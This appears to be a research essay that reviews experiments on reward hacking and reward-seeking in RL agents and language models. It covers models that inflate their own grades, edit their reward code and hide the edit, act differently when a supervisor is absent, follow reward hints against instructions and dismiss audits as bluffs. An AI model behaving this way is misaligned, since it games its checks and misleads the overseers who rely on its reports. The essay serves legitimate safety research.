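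Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, one using a relative of Q-learning and the other a policy-gradient method, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to earn high reward but did poorly on the hidden score in worlds where that score differs from the reward.

An agent that wanders into the bucket's cell during training immediately gets more reward, so a habit of going there and staying could by itself explain the tampering. Even an agent that wanted healthy tomatoes might stay, because the plants look fine to it. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could tell the bucket from a useful invention, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. Tampering in this garden therefore doesn't show that the agent represents reward, let alone values it.

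### The garden as a text game

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text for language models. The prompt contains a map, the symbol for the model's position, the four possible moves and a short history of recent steps. It does not mention a goal or a reward. The table gives average scores in the tomato garden for four models that Çağatan and Zhao had not trained on the task.

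| Model | Reward (plants that look watered) | Hidden score (plants that are watered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Three of the models evidently spent time under the bucket. They had no information that a reward existed or that the bucket affected it, so they may have gone there because it stood out on the map, not to tamper with the reward. In another world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score by accident. It walked straight onto a tile that can shut the agent down because it took the tile's symbol for an item to collect.

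Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, in two other worlds. The agent can't alter its reward in either world, but the reward differs from what the designers want.

In the boat race, the agent is meant to sail round a track. Entering an arrow tile in the right direction adds 3 to the reward, and every step subtracts 1. An agent that keeps stepping off an arrow and back on earns 1 every two steps, or 25 in a 50-step episode, the same as it would earn by sailing round the track. The two largest trained models moved back and forth, earning about 22 and making almost no progress round the track. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which was not trained on the task, sailed round and earned 24. A desire for reward therefore doesn't explain why the trained models preferred moving back and forth. They discovered this strategy early in training, and further training made it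 a habit.

In the other world, a short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, as one is in half the episodes. The designers want the agent to take the long way round every time, so the hidden score subtracts 30 for crossing the tile whether or not anyone is watching. The largest model ended with an average reward of roughly 40 and a hidden score of roughly 25. Reaching the goal earns 50, so a model that always took the short path would average less than 35. This model must have crossed the tile mainly when the supervisor was absent. It used a cue that predicted punishment, but training had rewarded this pattern, and a separate habit for each cue would produce it.

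### A learner that screens its own experience

Engineers can also design a learner that comes across the bucket without learning to use it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built one on top of ordinary value-learning algorithms in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

The learner has a model that predicts the reward for each action. When an observed reward differs a lot from the prediction, the learner makes two copies of itself. One copy trains for a while on all its past experience plus the new experience, and the other trains for just as long without the new experience. The learner then simulates how each copy would behave and scores it with its own present predictions:

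score = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

R is the predicted reward for each of the n simulated steps, and Q is the learned estimate of the return after those steps. The learner keeps the new experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. If the learner hits the switch and then pushes in a rock, it observes 10 where it predicted −1. The copy that trains on this experience starts to favour rocks. It scores lower under the learner's current predictions, which still give rocks a negative reward, so the learner discards the experience and restarts the episode.

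This method judges outcomes by the present reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues had analysed in theory. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the ordinary learners exploited the faulty reward, while the screened learners did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. In the tomato garden, screening worked only when the learner simulated the future with a world model that the bucket could not affect.

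Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the scores are never more than ε away from the return the designers intend, the learner always rejects an experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 1, and the intended return is 10 without the experience and 7 with it. The score is then at least 9 without the experience and at most 8 with it, so the learner rejects it.

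The method needs some early experience that contains no hacking. Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in safe versions of the grid worlds and from random movements in the robot tasks. Without it, the learner can't tell progress from hacking. If switched rocks had been common from the start, the learner might have come to value them and then rejected experiences that would have led it back to diamonds.

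The ordinary learners tampered because they got reward for it, so their behaviour could again be habit. The screened learner represents reward explicitly and uses its predictions to decide what to learn from, but the designers wrote that rule. Its success shows that such a learner can work, but not whether ordinary training produces agents that protect what they already value.

### Models that grade themselves

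Giving a model control of its reward can be as simple as letting it mark its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of one's own reward. The word comes from experiments with rats that could stimulate pleasure centres in their own brains.)

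The models summarised news articles, judged whether film reviews were positive, or did simple arithmetic. In one condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the last, the grade was the reward. Each model trained for 500 rounds.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both around 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, because the average grade was still about 0.55 above accuracy when the grades had no effect. The gap was 0.92 when the grades set the reward.

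The models learned by a policy-gradient method, which explains this result without assuming that they desire reward. A high grade counts as a high reward, so the update makes both the answer and the grade more probable, and a poor summary is reinforced as much as a good one with the same grade. Over hundreds of rounds, the model learns to write high numbers, and nothing in the reward keeps the summaries accurate.

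Africa and Ting prove that an agent maximising this reward should always give itself the top grade. The top grade earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is below 1, so the agent loses at least 1 − r on each step where it gives up the top grade. The proof shows which policy collects the most reward, but a model can also follow that policy out of habit. Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades, so a model with this habit can still do the task.

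The experiment shows that reward shaped the grades, but not that either model represented the connection between grades and reward. A devaluation test could tell us more. An experimenter could freeze the trained model and tell it that an outside grader now sets the reward and deducts points for inflated grades. If the model still gave itself top marks, even though it could repeat the new rule correctly and write a lower grade when asked, habit would be the better explanation.

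### From flattery to editing the reward

An experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, summarised in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), came closer to giving a model its first opportunity to tamper. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat, starting with mild ones. At first the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

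At the end of the series of tasks, they gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward. They never trained it in this setting. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730. In seven of these, it also changed a file to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful, and not on the series of tasks, never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

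Training had not rewarded the model for editing its reward, which rules out the simplest kind of habit. But it had rewarded altering a checklist, which is also a record of how well the model had done. A broader habit of changing whatever record keeps it from succeeding could explain both. The final test therefore differed from training in its details but was not a completely new kind of situation.

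After the researchers trained the model to stop flattering people, it edited its reward much less often, though still significantly more often than the helpful-only model. If the model had learned only a narrow habit of editing files, training away its flattery should not have affected that habit. The two behaviours seem to share a more general cause, which could be a desire for reward, a general readiness to cheat, or the model's picture of itself as an assistant that cheats. Additional training to make the model harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

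The researchers also gave the model a private space to plan in and told it that it was in training, because models of the time rarely worked this out for themselves. The experiment shows that a model can represent the code that assigns its reward and, in rare cases, act on it without direct training to do so. An inactive copy of the reward code, clearly labelled as having no effect, would have been a useful control. A model that valued reward would have no reason to edit the copy, while one that had learned to improve any score it could change might edit it anyway.

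MacDiarmid and colleagues claimed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models that learn to reward hack in training can also become misaligned in other ways. The hacks can't count as a first opportunity because training rewarded them. New kinds of misbehaviour could count, but if they earn no reward, they are evidence of something other than a desire for reward.

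*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran some of the same evaluations on o3, before any safety training, and found no misaligned behaviour. This is weak evidence against the claim, because o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the part of its training that the researchers examined.

### An open offer

In Mallen's honest tests, the model doesn't have to discover that it can change its own reward. As Redwood Research describes them, developers openly offer the model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated computer system, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

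A model that wants only a high reward on the current episode should accept the chance to change its reward, even if it realises that developers will then refuse to deploy it. A schemer and a model that wants influence after deployment should both decline. A refusal therefore can't distinguish these two from a model that only wants to do its job.

The main objection is that the model may not believe the offer. The developers might interrupt it as soon as it accepts, then train it not to accept again. Suppose the model can earn a reward of 0.8 by doing its ordinary task, and it expects accepting to earn 1 if the offer is real and 0 if the offer is a trap. Accepting is better only if the model assigns a probability above 80% to the offer being real, so a model that pursues only reward could still decline.

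Developers could try to build a reputation for keeping their word to models, or train models to trust them. Mallen thinks this might not work. If developers also train against the behaviour they find in honest tests, a reward-seeker may learn only to stop believing the offers. The test is therefore most useful before anyone has trained on its results.

Accepting has several explanations too. A model might read the offer as an instruction, or as permission to see what the controls do. To check, an experimenter could offer the model control over its real reward and, just as openly, control over a number that affects nothing. If the model believes both descriptions and accepts only control over the reward, it is using what it knows about reward. To learn whether it values reward as an end, the experimenter would also have to make sure that a high reward served none of its other goals.

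### Reasoning about the grader

Models sometimes write about graders even when they aren't offered control over their reward. OpenAI calls this metagaming, by analogy with a player in a tabletop game who uses knowledge from outside the story. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the situation described to it. For instance, it might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits a program.

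OpenAI found that metagaming increased during the stage of o3's training meant to improve its abilities. This stage included no alignment tasks, yet on alignment tests the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The broader habit of reasoning about graders also increased on ordinary engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

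By the end of this stage, the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be assessing it. It also searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. In one transcript it considered how to maximise its final reward and wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Like any written remark about reward, that sentence can be read in several ways, though it sounds like a statement of what the model values. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is sceptical that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

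One comparison shows that the model's reasoning depended on the consequences of its score. The researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. During training, it wrote more and more about being evaluated. This increase did not occur when they reversed the rule so that a score below that level would block deployment. A fixed habit of mentioning evaluations would have appeared in both versions.

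Alignment training had mixed effects on the finished o3. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

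These findings are good evidence that o3 came to reason about graders and rewards, and its search for a grader shows that such thoughts sometimes affected its actions. But the findings don't show that reward was its goal, because thinking about how a task will be assessed is useful for many purposes. OpenAI says it may be hard to tell whether a model's interest in reward is an end in itself or a means to something else.

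### Following the hint or the instructions

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test much like the one in which a late version of o3 answered 4 to please a grader. In this test, a stray field hints, contrary to the instructions, that an odd number will earn reward. A version of o3 from late in its abilities training followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model did, however the researchers worded the instructions.

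To check whether the model was just following any conspicuous hint, the researchers changed the name of the field. Over training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called a score or a grade, but not when it described a cost or a loss. This works somewhat like devaluation, since the hint is just as conspicuous but the model doesn't follow it when what it offers is no longer attractive. A habit of obeying stray hints would not have been so selective.

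The late version also went to considerable effort to get the reward. When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language known for being almost unreadable, the model worked out the meaning by reasoning alone and followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. Warnings of an audit had some effect but didn't stop it. When told that a person would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff.

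It isn't known how much training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI saw little successful reward hacking in this part of o3's training, so training had probably not often rewarded the model for ignoring instructions. But the model would have earned reward on many ordinary programming tasks by working out what the tests required, and following a hint about scoring may be an extension of that.

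Commenters on the post debate whether this is an honest test. One argues that only a model close to wanting reward on the episode would fall for it, since a schemer would avoid revealing itself so obviously. The reply was that the model often convinces itself that no one will catch it, or that the developers want it to follow the hint. A schemer might also calculate, correctly, that no company would heavily retrain a model over an odd number. The test is therefore strong evidence that beliefs about reward can override instructions in this model, but it doesn't establish whether reward was the model's final goal.

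### Signs inside the network

A model can think about its grader without writing anything down, so researchers also look for such thoughts in its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's reports on its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. According to the report on Claude Fable 5, that model increasingly kept track of whether its surroundings could be exploited for reward, and this tracking could affect its behaviour.

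The result for Opus 4.8 is evidence that the model represents the grader, but this kind of monitor can detect information that the network doesn't use. The causal effect in Fable 5 also shows that the model's behaviour sometimes depended on the information.

Researchers can look for such an effect by steering the model, for example by suppressing the activity pattern that represents the grader and checking whether the model cheats less. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a model that stopped cheating might still be inclined to please the grader but no longer detect it, like the maze agent that seemed not to see the cheese. An honest model might also use its awareness of a grader's flaws to warn its developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the findings in both reports as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

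### Thinking about later models

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how training on its actions will change later models. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests, and they had not tried to prompt such reasoning. The test environments did not mention training or future models.

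In some transcripts, GLM-5.3 reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour. In others, it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning.

This reasoning closely resembles what TurnTrout expected would stop a capable rubbish-collecting robot from pressing its own reward button. GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that a schemer could reason the same way to protect bad goals.

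They suspect that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, the model's reasoning about what would score well may have led to reasoning about how scoring well would affect it. They base this guess on reading many transcripts, and testing it would require versions of the model from different points in its training.

OpenAI describes similar reasoning in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. In some examples, the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it considered the risk and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its output to be excluded from training or for an episode to be given a negative reward.

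Models that reason like this represent reward in some detail, including how it affects them, and at least sometimes use that information. But a request for a negative reward is hard to explain if the model values reward for its own sake. It makes more sense if the model cares about how later versions will behave and sees reward as a way to influence them. Alternatively, the model may expect a grader to approve of such a scrupulous request and give it a high reward.
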